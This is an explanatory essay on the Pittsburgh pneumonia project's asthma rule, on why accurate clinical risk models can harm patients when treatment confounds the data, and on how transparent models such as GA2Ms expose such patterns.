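# Could a black-box model contain dangerous rules that a transparent model would reveal?

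## What was the pneumonia project, and what worry came out of it?

A risk model is a program that takes in facts about a person, such as age and blood pressure, and returns the probability of an outcome, such as death. Researchers usually build one by collecting records of many past cases with known outcomes (the training data) and running a learning method that searches for a function to fit them. Some methods produce a transparent model, whose whole function people can read, such as a list of if-then rules or a formula with one weight for each fact. Others produce a black-box model, whose function people cannot read even though they can inspect every number in it. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are the usual examples.

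People use machine learning to find regularities that nobody deliberately put into the model. A hidden rule is a regularity that a model has learned without its users knowing. It is dangerous if acting on it would harm people, which can be the case even when the rule holds in the training data.

The best-known case comes from a pneumonia project in Pittsburgh in the 1990s. According to one team member, who has described the episode in print since 2015, a rule learner (a program that derives readable if-then rules from data) produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. By the same account, the team then decided against using a neural network on patients, although it was their most accurate model, because nobody could tell what else it had learned. The project's own papers cover the data and methods in detail but contain very little about the episode.

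### The project and its data

The Cost-Effective HealthCare (CEHC) project ran at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and brought together a research team on the outcomes of pneumonia patients and machine-learning groups at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wrote that the project aimed to lower the cost of care by identifying patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) who could safely be treated at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) reported that the disease accounted for more than 900,000 US hospital admissions and more than $3 billion in health-care costs in 1987, and that patients with mild cases would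 usually be more comfortable at home.

The model was meant to help doctors who were unsure where to treat a patient. Ambrosino and colleagues hoped for one that needed only a few key findings and that a doctor could work through on paper. They therefore preferred simple models from early on, but for reasons of convenience.

The data came from MedisGroups, a database the company MediQual compiled mainly to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. It covered 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. The team kept adults with a principal diagnosis of pneumonia who had come from home or a nursing home. They excluded patients with AIDS or a positive HIV test, whose pneumonia has different causes and outcomes, and patients who had been in hospital in the previous week. That left 14,199 people, of whom about 11% died. For each patient,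 the team used 46 findings (47 by the 1995 count) that clinicians had chosen as likely to be relevant to survival, including age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray results. Asthma was recorded as a yes-or-no entry in the patient's history.

Everyone in the database was an inpatient, so the team had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

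The researchers randomly chose 9,847 cases for training and kept the other 4,352 for testing. A held-out test like this uses cases from the same source that were not used in training. It detects when a model has memorised its training cases and does badly on others.

### The competing methods and how to score them

Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods in the 1997 paper. Two of them matter most to what followed. One was logistic regression, a standard tool of medical statistics, which fits a formula of this kind:

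log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of death, each x is a finding about the patient, and each b is a weight that the method estimates from the training data. If x₁ is 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 for everyone else, then a negative b₁ means that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A reader can see the sign of the weight, and can change it. (The 1997 model also had nine terms for pairs of findings, which makes it a little harder to read than this.)

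The other was a neural network. The team gave it the 46 findings as 63 inputs, because the 17 findings with continuous values went in twice, once as raw numbers and once as categories. Each of eight intermediate units took a weighted sum of all 63 inputs and passed it through a smooth curve, and a final unit combined the eight results into a prediction. The network had about 600 weights. Eight of them applied to asthma, one for each intermediate unit, so no single weight showed asthma's effect on the prediction. Because of the curves, that effect could also vary with the patient's other findings.

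The other six methods were the rule learner, a nearest-neighbour method that looked up the 400 past patients most similar to a new one, a simple Bayesian classifier, a tree built from logistic regressions, and two techniques that searched for networks of statistical dependence among the findings.

In later accounts of the project, the models are scored by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Suppose a model assigns risks of 30% and 10% to two patients who died, and 20%, 5% and 2% to three who survived. The patient who died has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the predictions counts, so a model can have a high AUC even if all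 its percentages are too high.

In 1997 the team used a different measure, closer to the decision a doctor faces. With each model, they selected a given share of the test patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those patients had died.

### How the rule learner worked

The rule learner was really two programs, one to generate rules and one to choose among them.

The first, RL (for Rule Learner), searched for rules of the form "if this feature and that feature hold, then predict this outcome". Ambrosino and colleagues printed two examples, one predicting low risk for a patient younger than 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5, and the other predicting high risk for a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60. RL began with general rules and moved on to more specific ones. It kept a rule if its strength passed a threshold and it covered at least one case that earlier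 rules had not. Strength depended on the rule's right and wrong predictions on the training cases and on how common each outcome was. The 1997 team ran RL at four thresholds, from 0.60 to 0.95, and pooled the results into 738 candidate rules.

The second program, OP (for Optimizer), chose a subset of the candidates, and here the team faced a problem with ordinary accuracy. About 89% of the patients survived. A program that called everyone low risk would therefore be right 89% of the time and would be useless to a doctor. Sending home a patient who then dies is a far worse mistake than admitting one who would have recovered anyway, so the team gave the two mistakes different prices. With N patients in all, the misclassification cost of a set of rules is

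(c × deaths among patients called low risk + survivors called high risk) / N

where c is the number of needless admissions that count as heavily as one missed death. OP put the strongest rule at the top of a list. It then rated the remaining rules again, with more weight on the training cases that the rules on the list had got wrong, added the best of them, and repeated the process. Next it worked down the finished list, trying no rules at all, then the first rule alone, then the first two, and so on, and settled on whichever set had the lowest cost on the training data. When rules disagreed about a patient, OP added up the strengths on each side and the larger sum won. A patient whom no rule covered counted as high risk.

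The results depended heavily on the choice of c. At c = 1, which weights both mistakes equally, the selected rules classified 98.9% of the test patients as low risk and were correct for 90% of all patients. But the low-risk group included 422 of the 451 patients who died. At c = 30, the rules classified 1,521 patients as low risk, about 35% of the test set, and 15 of them died. That is a death rate of 1%, which the project's clinicians thought acceptable. Overall accuracy fell to 45% because the rules now classified many survivors as high risk.

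If patients with asthma died rarely enough in the training data, RL would keep a rule predicting their survival, because the rule would score well regardless of why they survived. The six sets of rules that the 1997 team built held between 90 and 427 rules each, with an average of 204. A person could read any one rule at a glance, but reading a whole set would take hours.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) opens with an episode from the pneumonia project at Carnegie Mellon, of which Rich Caruana, the first author, had been a member. According to the paper, the rule learner learned "has asthma, therefore lower risk" from one of the project's datasets, meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

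The rule runs against medical sense, but it matched the data. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. The training data recorded outcomes under whatever treatment the patients had received, so a model trained on them could correctly predict that asthma patients survive. But the project meant to use these predictions to decide whom to admit, and a doctor who followed the rule would send home patients whose survival had depended on being in hospital.

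The project's goal was a clinical trial, and the neural networks were strong candidates for it. But the team reasoned, according to the 2015 paper, that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The paper lists several ways to repair such a network. One could retrain it without the asthma patients, remove asthma from the inputs, or record the asthma patients as deaths to stand in for the intensive care they had needed, though the authors concede that this last option confuses care with death.

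So the team could have dealt with asthma, but its stated reason for dropping the networks was that nobody could read them, which made it hard to know what other problems might need fixing. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment and so die less often, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk, and its predictions might count against admitting them. Nobody had observed this in the data. To "do no harm", they write, the team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, even at a lower AUC. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could repair it by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

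Two years later, Caruana (2017) gave more detail in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary for a conference session. The rule turned up one night, and the team took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data, since they regarded asthma as a serious risk in pneumonia and treated it accordingly. Caruana adds another cause, which is that people with asthma probably pay closer attention to their breathing and so come in sooner when something is wrong.

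### What the project's own papers contain

None of this appears in the 1995 paper. Ambrosino and colleagues mention asthma once, in a list of the findings they used, and neither of their two sample rules concerns it. The omission is weak evidence, because their subject was a method for setting how heavily to weigh mistakes, and they say they chose not to emphasise the rule learner's results.

The 1997 paper is longer and covers the whole comparison, so the story would have fit more naturally there. But it has the same two sample rules and no asthma rule, and asthma appears only as a variable. Cooper and colleagues come close to the later worry in one passage, where they call the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness. They write that it is difficult "to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned", and difficult to build in medical knowledge that the training data lack. But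 they name no harmful pattern and report no decision against the network. When they discuss which models might suit practice, they consider how many variables and parameters each one has and whether it would fit on a paper guideline. They also sketch a trial in which some clinicians would have a decision aid and others would not, and they don't rule out any of the eight methods for it.

In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues returned to the problem with different data and much the same team, including Caruana. They studied 2,287 patients from five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated in hospital and some at home. The outcome they predicted included severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as death. The rule learner's final set had shrunk to 35 rules on 22 variables.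 Asthma is not among the variables they list, so the famous rule cannot have come from this set. They also did not reject the neural network, which ranked patients best, with an AUC of 0.863, and they estimated what the health system might save by following its recommendations. They cautioned that the estimate was preliminary and that any real benefit would need experimental study. The obstacle they named was that hospitals did not yet hold the necessary data electronically.

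This and the later story could both be true, since the team could have judged a network too risky for a trial in the mid-1990s and still written in its favour ten years later, with better data. But someone who read only the 1995, 1997 and 2005 papers would not guess that the project had ever rejected a neural network as dangerous.

The earliest printed account of the asthma rule therefore seems to be the one from 2015, about twenty years after the event. There may be an earlier one in *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning of rule-based models* (Ambrosino and Buchanan, 1999), since a rule that doctors had found absurd would have been a good example of how their knowledge could improve a rule learner.

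The asthma pattern is the best-supported part of the account. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of transparent model to the same 14,199 patients, using the original division into training and test cases, and it again learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Anyone with the data could repeat that. The rest of the episode, including the doctors' answer and the decision about the trial, rests on a participant's memory. His presence counts for a good deal, and nothing in the older papers contradicts him outright. The intensive care explanation is plausible but has even less support, because the 2015 paper's account of the episode gives no count of asthma patients in intensive care and no comparison of how quickly they reached it.

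### How the story shifts in the telling

According to the 2015 paper, hospitals usually put these patients in intensive care. In the 2017 version, they "probably" went straight into hospital, "or possibly even" into intensive care, and the source is the doctors' opinion at a meeting. The later, more cautious version is probably closer to what the team knew at the time, and someone who read only the 2015 paper would mistake a conjecture for a finding.

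A second change concerns the other suspicious patterns that Caruana and his co-authors found when they fitted the newer model. The 2015 paper lists chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as conditions that seemed to lower the risk of death. In 2017 Caruana lists chest pain and heart disease. Lung disease and heart disease are separate entries in the data, so the two accounts differ on what the model contained. The argument doesn't depend on which is right, but the 2015 paper is a safer source for the details than later summaries because it prints the model's curves.

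The accuracy figures are also easy to mix up, because they come from two datasets. The 2015 paper cites them to show how much accuracy the team gave up by dropping the neural networks. On one dataset, the neural net had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On the other, the gap was only about 0.02. The larger gap matches the results that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 for the 2,287 patients (0.863 against 0.774), where the models predicted complications and intensive care as well as death. The smaller gap belongs to the 14,199 inpatients, the group in which the 2015 model found the asthma pattern. A retelling that pairs the asthma rule with 0.86 and 0.77 has very likely combined two different studies.

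Even the 2015 paper gives two versions of why the team decided against the neural network. Its introduction says that the team could have repaired the asthma problem and that they rejected the network because of the problems they didn't know about. A few pages later, it says that the asthma pattern "prevented clinical trials with the very accurate neural net model". People who know the story second-hand could easily pick up this shorter version, in which one bad rule was enough to reject the network. That argument is much weaker, since the obvious reply would be to fix the rule.

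### The argument in steps

The argument below follows the fuller version in the 2015 introduction, with the point about test accuracy made explicit from the 2017 summary.

1. The training data contain a pattern that is true of the patients in them and that would harm patients if doctors acted on it. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma die less often than others.
2. A held-out test does not expose the pattern. The neural network was accurate on the test cases, and Caruana writes that this was not enough to make the team confident in it.
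3. A transparent model trained on the same data does expose it. The team found the asthma rule by reading what the rule learner had produced.
4. The black-box model has learned the pattern too. The 2015 authors treat this as certain.
5. The black-box model may have learned other harmful patterns that no one has noticed. The authors claim only that this is possible, and they think it more of a risk because the network was more accurate than the rules and so may have picked up more from the data.
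6. Therefore doctors should not use the black-box model on patients, and should prefer a model that people can read and correct, even if it is less accurate.

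## Why did good test results not rule out a dangerous rule?

A held-out test shows whether a model predicts well for new patients who receive the same care as the patients it learned from. The pneumonia team meant to change that care by sending home patients with a low predicted risk. Everyone in their data had been in hospital, so no score on those data could show how patients would do at home.

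### What the test measured

Cooper and colleagues randomly split one group of inpatients into training and test cases, so their test could expose patterns that had arisen by chance in the training cases. But the asthma pattern was not due to chance. If hospitals sent asthmatics to intensive care, they did so in both sets, and asthmatics died less often in both. A model that had learned the pattern would therefore score better on the test than one that had missed it. Caruana's lecture slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, make the same point about all the patterns of this kind that he found in the pneumonia data.

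Treatment affects the prediction even when the model has no information about treatment. Suppose that hospitals send 70% of asthmatics to intensive care, where 5% die, and 30% to an ordinary ward, where 15% die. The death rate in the records is then

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%

A model whose only input is that a patient has asthma will correctly predict 8%. If the hospitals had kept everyone on the ward, the figure for the same patients might have been 15% or more.

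Usual care is whatever treatment the patients in the training data received. A doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs to know two probabilities:

usual-care risk = P(death | the patient's findings, usual care)

home risk = P(death | the same findings, sent home)

The pneumonia data show only patients' risk under usual care. Even data from enough patients to calculate that risk exactly would not show their risk at home.

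*2-Step Agent* (2026), a paper on how people learn from AI predictions, gives a small mathematical example of how a well-calibrated prediction can lead to a harmful decision. A patient's outcome (higher is better) is X + N × A plus random noise, where X is a known finding, A is the amount of treatment and N is the effect of each unit of treatment. The best prediction a model can make from X alone is X + N × (the average treatment in the past). If X is 1 and the prediction is 2, N times the past average must be 1. That fits a helpful treatment (N = 1) with a past average of 1 and a harmful one (N = −1) with a past average of −1 equally well, on a scale where treatment can be negative. Someone who is wrong about past treatment can therefore take a perfectly calibrated prediction as evidence against a treatment that works, and withhold it.

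The Pittsburgh team knew about the gap. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote in 1995 that a model for choosing outpatients should ideally learn from outpatients too, and they stated their assumption that low-risk inpatients would do no worse at home. They named the two predicted classes "low risk" and "high risk", rather than "home" and "hospital", because the model had learned to predict deaths in hospital. They planned to check the assumption on data from the Pneumonia PORT study, which covered both inpatients and outpatients.

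Outpatient data would have helped, but doctors choose whom to send home. If they send home only the asthmatics with the mildest pneumonia, the death rate among those patients will underestimate the risk for other asthmatics. The team's 2005 study didn't list asthma among its variables and doesn't settle how asthmatics fared at home.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Of 10,000 pneumonia inpatients, 1,000 have asthma. Under usual care, 80 of the asthmatics (8%) and 990 of the other 9,000 patients (11%) die. If the asthmatics went home instead, 20% of them would die.

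Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's only input is whether a patient has asthma. A perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose predicted risks match the observed death rates, predicts an 8% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. Suppose also that doctors send home anyone with a predicted risk below 10%. The table compares this model with two others. The AUC counts a pair of patients with the same predicted risk as half.

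| Predicted risk for asthmatics | Predicted risk for others | AUC under usual care | Who goes home | Deaths among the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (matches the records) | 11% | 0.514 | All asthmatics | 1,190 |
| 10.7% (ignores asthma) | 10.7% | 0.500 | Nobody | 1,070 |
| 20% (their home risk) | 11% | 0.486 | Nobody | 1,070 |

The model with the best score is the only one that causes additional deaths. Sending the asthmatics home increases deaths from 80 to 200. The differences in AUC are small because asthma is the only finding here, but the dangerous model scores higher in every comparison.

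Checking calibration would not reveal the dangerous rule either. A held-out test on 3,000 of these patients would include about 300 asthmatics. About 24 of them would die, matching the dangerous model's prediction of 24. A model that estimated their risk if they were sent home would predict 60 deaths, so it would look badly wrong.

The 20% is an assumption. Nobody has measured the real figure, which depends on why asthmatics did well. If intensive care saved them, they would lose that protection at home. If they did well partly because they noticed symptoms early and came in with milder pneumonia, the other cause Caruana mentioned, they would keep some of the advantage. Inpatient records can't separate the two causes.

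### The wrong-question criticism

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) treats the pneumonia case as an example of using a model for the wrong question. The researchers trained the model to estimate a patient's chance of surviving with usual inpatient care, but they wanted to know the chance of surviving without that care. The original team had stated the assumption connecting the two, so Lasko and colleagues mostly criticize later readers who missed it.

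Lasko and colleagues argue that Caruana and his co-authors found patients for whom the assumption failed, butที่should have pointed out in their 2015 paper that the model was estimating something else. Instead, they proposed changing the asthma term by hand, along with any others that looked wrong. Later authors who cited only the 2015 paper blamed machine learning itself, saying that the model had picked up subtle patterns and lacked vital context. Others said that the data were distorted. Lasko and colleagues agree that the data were distorted relative to the question about patients at home, but don't consider this the core problem.

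The invented example supports their view of the patch. Suppose an editor raises the asthmatics' predicted risk from 8% to 11%, the same as everyone else's. The asthmatics now stay in hospital, which is an improvement. But 11% has no better basis as an estimate of their risk at home, and the editor could not have learned from the data that the right number was 20%. The predictions for the other 9,000 patients also estimate risk under usual care, and some of those patients may have low predicted risks because of treatment they would lose at home.

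Someone still had to notice the problem. The assumption had been in print since 1995, but it was too general to show which patients it failed for. The readable rule identified one such group. Lasko and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the 2015 work shows the value of interpretable models "because it highlighted this problem". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also says that interpretable models made the error easier to see, and so possible to fix.

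Both sides are partly right. The fault lay in the choice of question, and the team used a readable rule to find a case where that choice mattered. But the rule's readers saw a problem with it only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia.

Readers can also misinterpret a visible number. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of covid-19 deaths, built from the records of more than 17 million adults in the UK, in which current smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. The model's developers warned against reading this as cause and effect. Policy-makers at first took it to mean that smoking protected people, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies. A likely explanation is that the model also included lung diseases caused by smoking, so it attributed part of smoking's harm to them.

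### The same model for an insurer

Caruana wrote in 2017 that whether a model is correct depends on what people use it for. He gave the example of a health insurer that wants to know how much to charge and how much to set aside for the care of patients who survive. The asthma pattern improves the insurer's forecasts. In the invented example, an insurer that relies on the 8% death rate expects 920 of the 1,000 asthmatics to survive, and 920 do. If it used the 20% rate, it would plan for only 800 survivors and set aside too little money.

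The insurer's forecast does not affect how hospitals treat patients, so the insurer can correctly use the risk under usual care, at least until hospitals change their practice for some other reason. But a doctor who uses the same estimate to decide whom to admit changes the treatment that the estimate's accuracy depends on.

Caruana and his critics agree on more than the criticism suggests, but they differ over where the fault lies and how to address it. Caruana locates the problem "in the data" and proposes a readable model that people can repair before they use it on patients. Lasko and colleagues think the model was never designed to answer the doctor's question, which is what would happen if the hospital did something different. They have the better argument on that point, because the records accurately described what had happened to inpatients.

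### Other accurate models that could harm patients

The same gap affects models that doctors use today. According to van Geloven and colleagues, QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, was built without taking account of people who started statins during those ten years. Someone may have a low predicted risk because similar people later took statins, so a low prediction doesn't mean that the person would be safe without them. This closely resembles the asthma case, although van Geloven and colleagues describe it as a flaw in the model's design and don't report a count of patients harmed.

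A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, covered 58 studies. All of them used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Leaving out untreated patients created the same difficulty as the lack of patients at home in the pneumonia database.

Adding treatment to the model as another input is not enough either. In a New Zealand model for heart disease, a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication has an estimated five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry lowers the estimate to 8%. This does not mean she should stop taking it, because people on the medication probably had a history of high blood pressure that raised their risk and that the model did not include.

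Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed theory in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They examine when using a model makes patients worse off, and whether its accuracy afterwards would reveal the harm. In their central example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, so it treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefited most from treatment.

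In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months, and a model that ranks patients by tumour speed has an AUC of 0.60. The centre then stops treating the fast group, and their survival falls to 20%. Another 100 people die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

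In the asthma case, by contrast, harm lowers the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which combinations of past treatment, type of outcome and change in AUC indicate harm. If everyone was treated before, the outcome is a bad one such as death, and doctors now treat only high-risk patients, a harmful model loses AUC. In the invented pneumonia example, sending the asthmatics home lowers the model's AUC from 0.514 to 0.461, but the drop appears only after 120 additional people have died.

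Retraining would not necessarily solve the problem. If the hospital retrained the pneumonia model on the new records alone, the model would learn that asthmatics have a 20% risk, and doctors would admit them again. The next records would show a risk of 8%, and doctors would send them home again. In the radiotherapy case, retraining makes matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case in which doctors deny ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. A transplant patient with a predicted survival of 9% receives no ECMO and dies, and after retraining the model predicts 0% survival for such patients.

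van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions. The pneumonia project is an exception worth noting, because it wanted deaths to stay the same while patients recovered more cheaply and comfortably at home. For that purpose, a model that stayed calibrated would have been a success.

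These mathematical results cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no finding, where either everyone or nobody received the treatment in the past. They prove that an accurate model can harm patients, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think the warnings go too far. They object to the claim that any prediction model without a causal basis may be futile or harmful. They write that such a model is meant to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, whether or not the inputs cause it. That is a fair defence of many uses, and van Geloven and colleagues accept that ordinary risk models can help with planning care or supporting patients psychologically. But it doesn't cover the pneumonia model, which was meant to be used to decide whether patients received the treatment that lowered their risk.

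### Studies that would catch the problem without reading the model

Testing the model at another hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma pattern, because other hospitals also treat asthmatics with pneumonia aggressively. *From algorithms to action* argues that larger datasets, more flexible algorithms and even further accuracy checks on new patients do not show what happens when the treatment changes, so a study has to examine that directly.

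One way is to use records in which similar patients received different treatments. *Prediction Under Interventions* describes a method for this. To judge predictions for a given treatment, researchers follow each patient only for as long as the patient stays on it. They then give extra weight to patients who resemble those who dropped out of the comparison. In simulations, the method detected models that predicted badly. It needs three conditions:

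- A patient's recorded outcome under a treatment must be the outcome that the treatment would produce in use (consistency).
- Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each treatment (positivity).
- The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome (exchangeability).

The pneumonia database violates positivity because nobody in it was treated at home, and reweighting could not have fixed that. Even with suitable records, researchers cannot fully confirm that they have met the conditions. For that reason, *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study using the New Zealand heart data, describes checking this kind of prediction as an outstanding challenge.

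A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their predictions would need careful validation, "preferably through randomized trials". van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others don't. If the patients of those with access do worse, we can conclude that the model is harmful without inspecting its rules.

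Such trials are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues point out that one can take several years, by which time hospitals may treat patients differently and the model may be out of date. Researchers would therefore like to apply the results of an old trial to a new model. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) shows that this requires further assumptions about how doctors respond. One is that doctors rely more on a model that performs better, so its correct predictions help patients more and its mistakes harm them more.

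In the invented pneumonia example, the death rate would be 11.9% in hospitals with the model and 10.7% in the others. A trial with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting this difference would need about 11,000 patients on each side, and more if patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

The trial could be much smaller if the researchers also ran the model silently in the comparison hospitals and compared only the patients it called low risk. They would not need to know that these patients had asthma. If 20% of them died in the hospitals that used the model and 8% died in the others, about 130 low-risk patients in each group would be enough. In a real trial, the low-risk group would also include many people who do just as well at home, which would make the difference harder to detect. Even in the small trial, researchers would detect the harm only by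 letting it happen, with about 26 deaths among the low-risk patients in the hospitals that used the model and about 10 in the others.

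## What does a transparent model show that a black box hides?

Reading a model is cheaper than running a trial, and it can be done before anyone uses the model on patients. Since the 1990s, most of what researchers have found in the pneumonia records has come from a newer kind of transparent model, the generalized additive model (GAM), which people read as a set of graphs.

### From one weight to one curve

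Logistic regression gives each finding a single weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the finding increases. Body temperature doesn't work like that, since very low and very high readings are both dangerous. A GAM replaces each weight with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a shape function, a curve that shows how much a finding adds to or subtracts from the total at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because the model adds the curves together, a reader can study them one at a time.

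A plain GAM cannot represent an interaction, which is an effect of one finding that depends on another. A GA2M adds terms for selected pairs of findings:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

People read each pair term as a heat map, with one finding on each axis and colour showing the score. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found an interaction between age and cancer that two separate curves could not have shown. Among patients with cancer, the term put the youngest at the highest risk, while among the others risk rose with age. The researchers suggest that cancers acquired in childhood explain the difference.

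### How the model learns its curves

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, compared many ways of fitting these curves. The one that worked best builds them from very small decision trees, through a process called boosting:

1. The program starts with every curve flat at zero.
2. It takes one input, such as age, and works out how far the current predictions are from the actual outcomes. These leftover errors are the residuals.
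3. It fits a small tree to the residuals using age alone. A tree with three leaves cuts the ages into three ranges and gives each range its own correction.
4. It adds the corrections to the age curve, then moves on to the next input with fresh residuals. After the last input it returns to the first.
5. It stops when further rounds no longer improve predictions on a part of the training data that it has set aside.

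The finished curve is a sum of many small steps, so it can bend or jump at any value. Trees with two to four leaves gave the best results, and larger trees tended to memorise the training cases.

To measure how stable the curves are, the program retrains the model on random resamples of the patients and averages the results, a method called bagging. Caruana and his co-authors used 100 resamples for the pneumonia data. The spread among the 100 versions of a curve gives its error bars, which widen where there are few patients.

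The program adds pairs of findings last. The 46 pneumonia findings form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs, far too many to read. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced a quick way to rank them. The program freezes the single-finding curves and computes the residuals. For each pair, it splits each input at one point, which sorts the patients into four groups, and predicts each group's average residual. It tries different split points and scores the pair by how much the best ones reduce the error. It then trains full heat maps for the highest-ranked pairs. The pneumonia model kept 10 pairs.

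The ranking can be wrong. On artificial data with 11 true interactions, the program ranked ten correctly but placed a false pair above the eleventh. Correlated inputs can also produce false pairs, although in the same experiments the weight of such a pair shrank during training.

Finally, the program centres each term, shifting it so that its average over the training patients is zero, and sets b₀ to match the overall death rate. Centring makes the graphs easier to read, because a score above zero means a higher risk than average. It also lets someone delete a term without raising or lowering the predictions overall.

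### Reading a curve in log-odds

The scores on the graphs are in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% risk of death means odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.111. Adding log-odds scores multiplies the odds. If a patient with asthma scores 0.223 lower than one without, the model multiplies the odds of death by 0.8, which is the odds ratio for asthma.

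Take a patient who would have a 10% risk without asthma:

odds with asthma = 0.111 × 0.8 = 0.089

risk with asthma = 0.089 / 1.089 = 8.2%

Suppose the patient also has a history of chest pain, with an odds ratio of 0.7:

odds with both = 0.089 × 0.7 = 0.062

risk with both = 0.062 / 1.062 = 5.9%

A score of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to 23%. The same score changes the risk by different amounts depending on the patient's starting risk. For example, an odds ratio of 0.8 lowers a 10% risk by less than two percentage points and a 50% risk by more than five.

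Each curve shows how a finding changes the model's prediction when the other inputs are held fixed. Caruana and his co-authors warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change some of the other curves, because findings are correlated. A curve therefore shows exactly how the model uses a finding to make predictions, but it is much weaker evidence about what causes deaths.

### What the GA2M found in the pneumonia records

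The GA2M had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857 on the original test cases, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a large ensemble of decision trees. That made the GA2M roughly as accurate as the 1990s neural network.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, as asthma did, and the original project had not noticed either effect. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these effects too, but they left the question to further investigation.

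In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted GAMs to the same records and measured the three effects. A history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. They report that the estimates hardly depend on the type of model or fitting method. The effects are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one program, but this isn't independent confirmation, since the patients are the same and Caruana worked on both studies.

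The effects multiply. A patient with all three conditions, who would otherwise have a 10% risk, gets

odds = 0.111 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.051

which is a predicted risk of 4.9%. If the project had found the asthma rule and removed only that, the prediction would still have been 6.0%. This supports the team's worry in the 1990s, since patterns of the kind they feared were present in the data and they had found only one of them.

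Other graphs showed how hospitals had recorded the data. Blood urea nitrogen (BUN) is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Most patients have a BUN of 0 in the records, which means nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. The model predicts a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. If a hospital skipped the test because the laboratory was busy, the model would still lower the patient's predicted risk.

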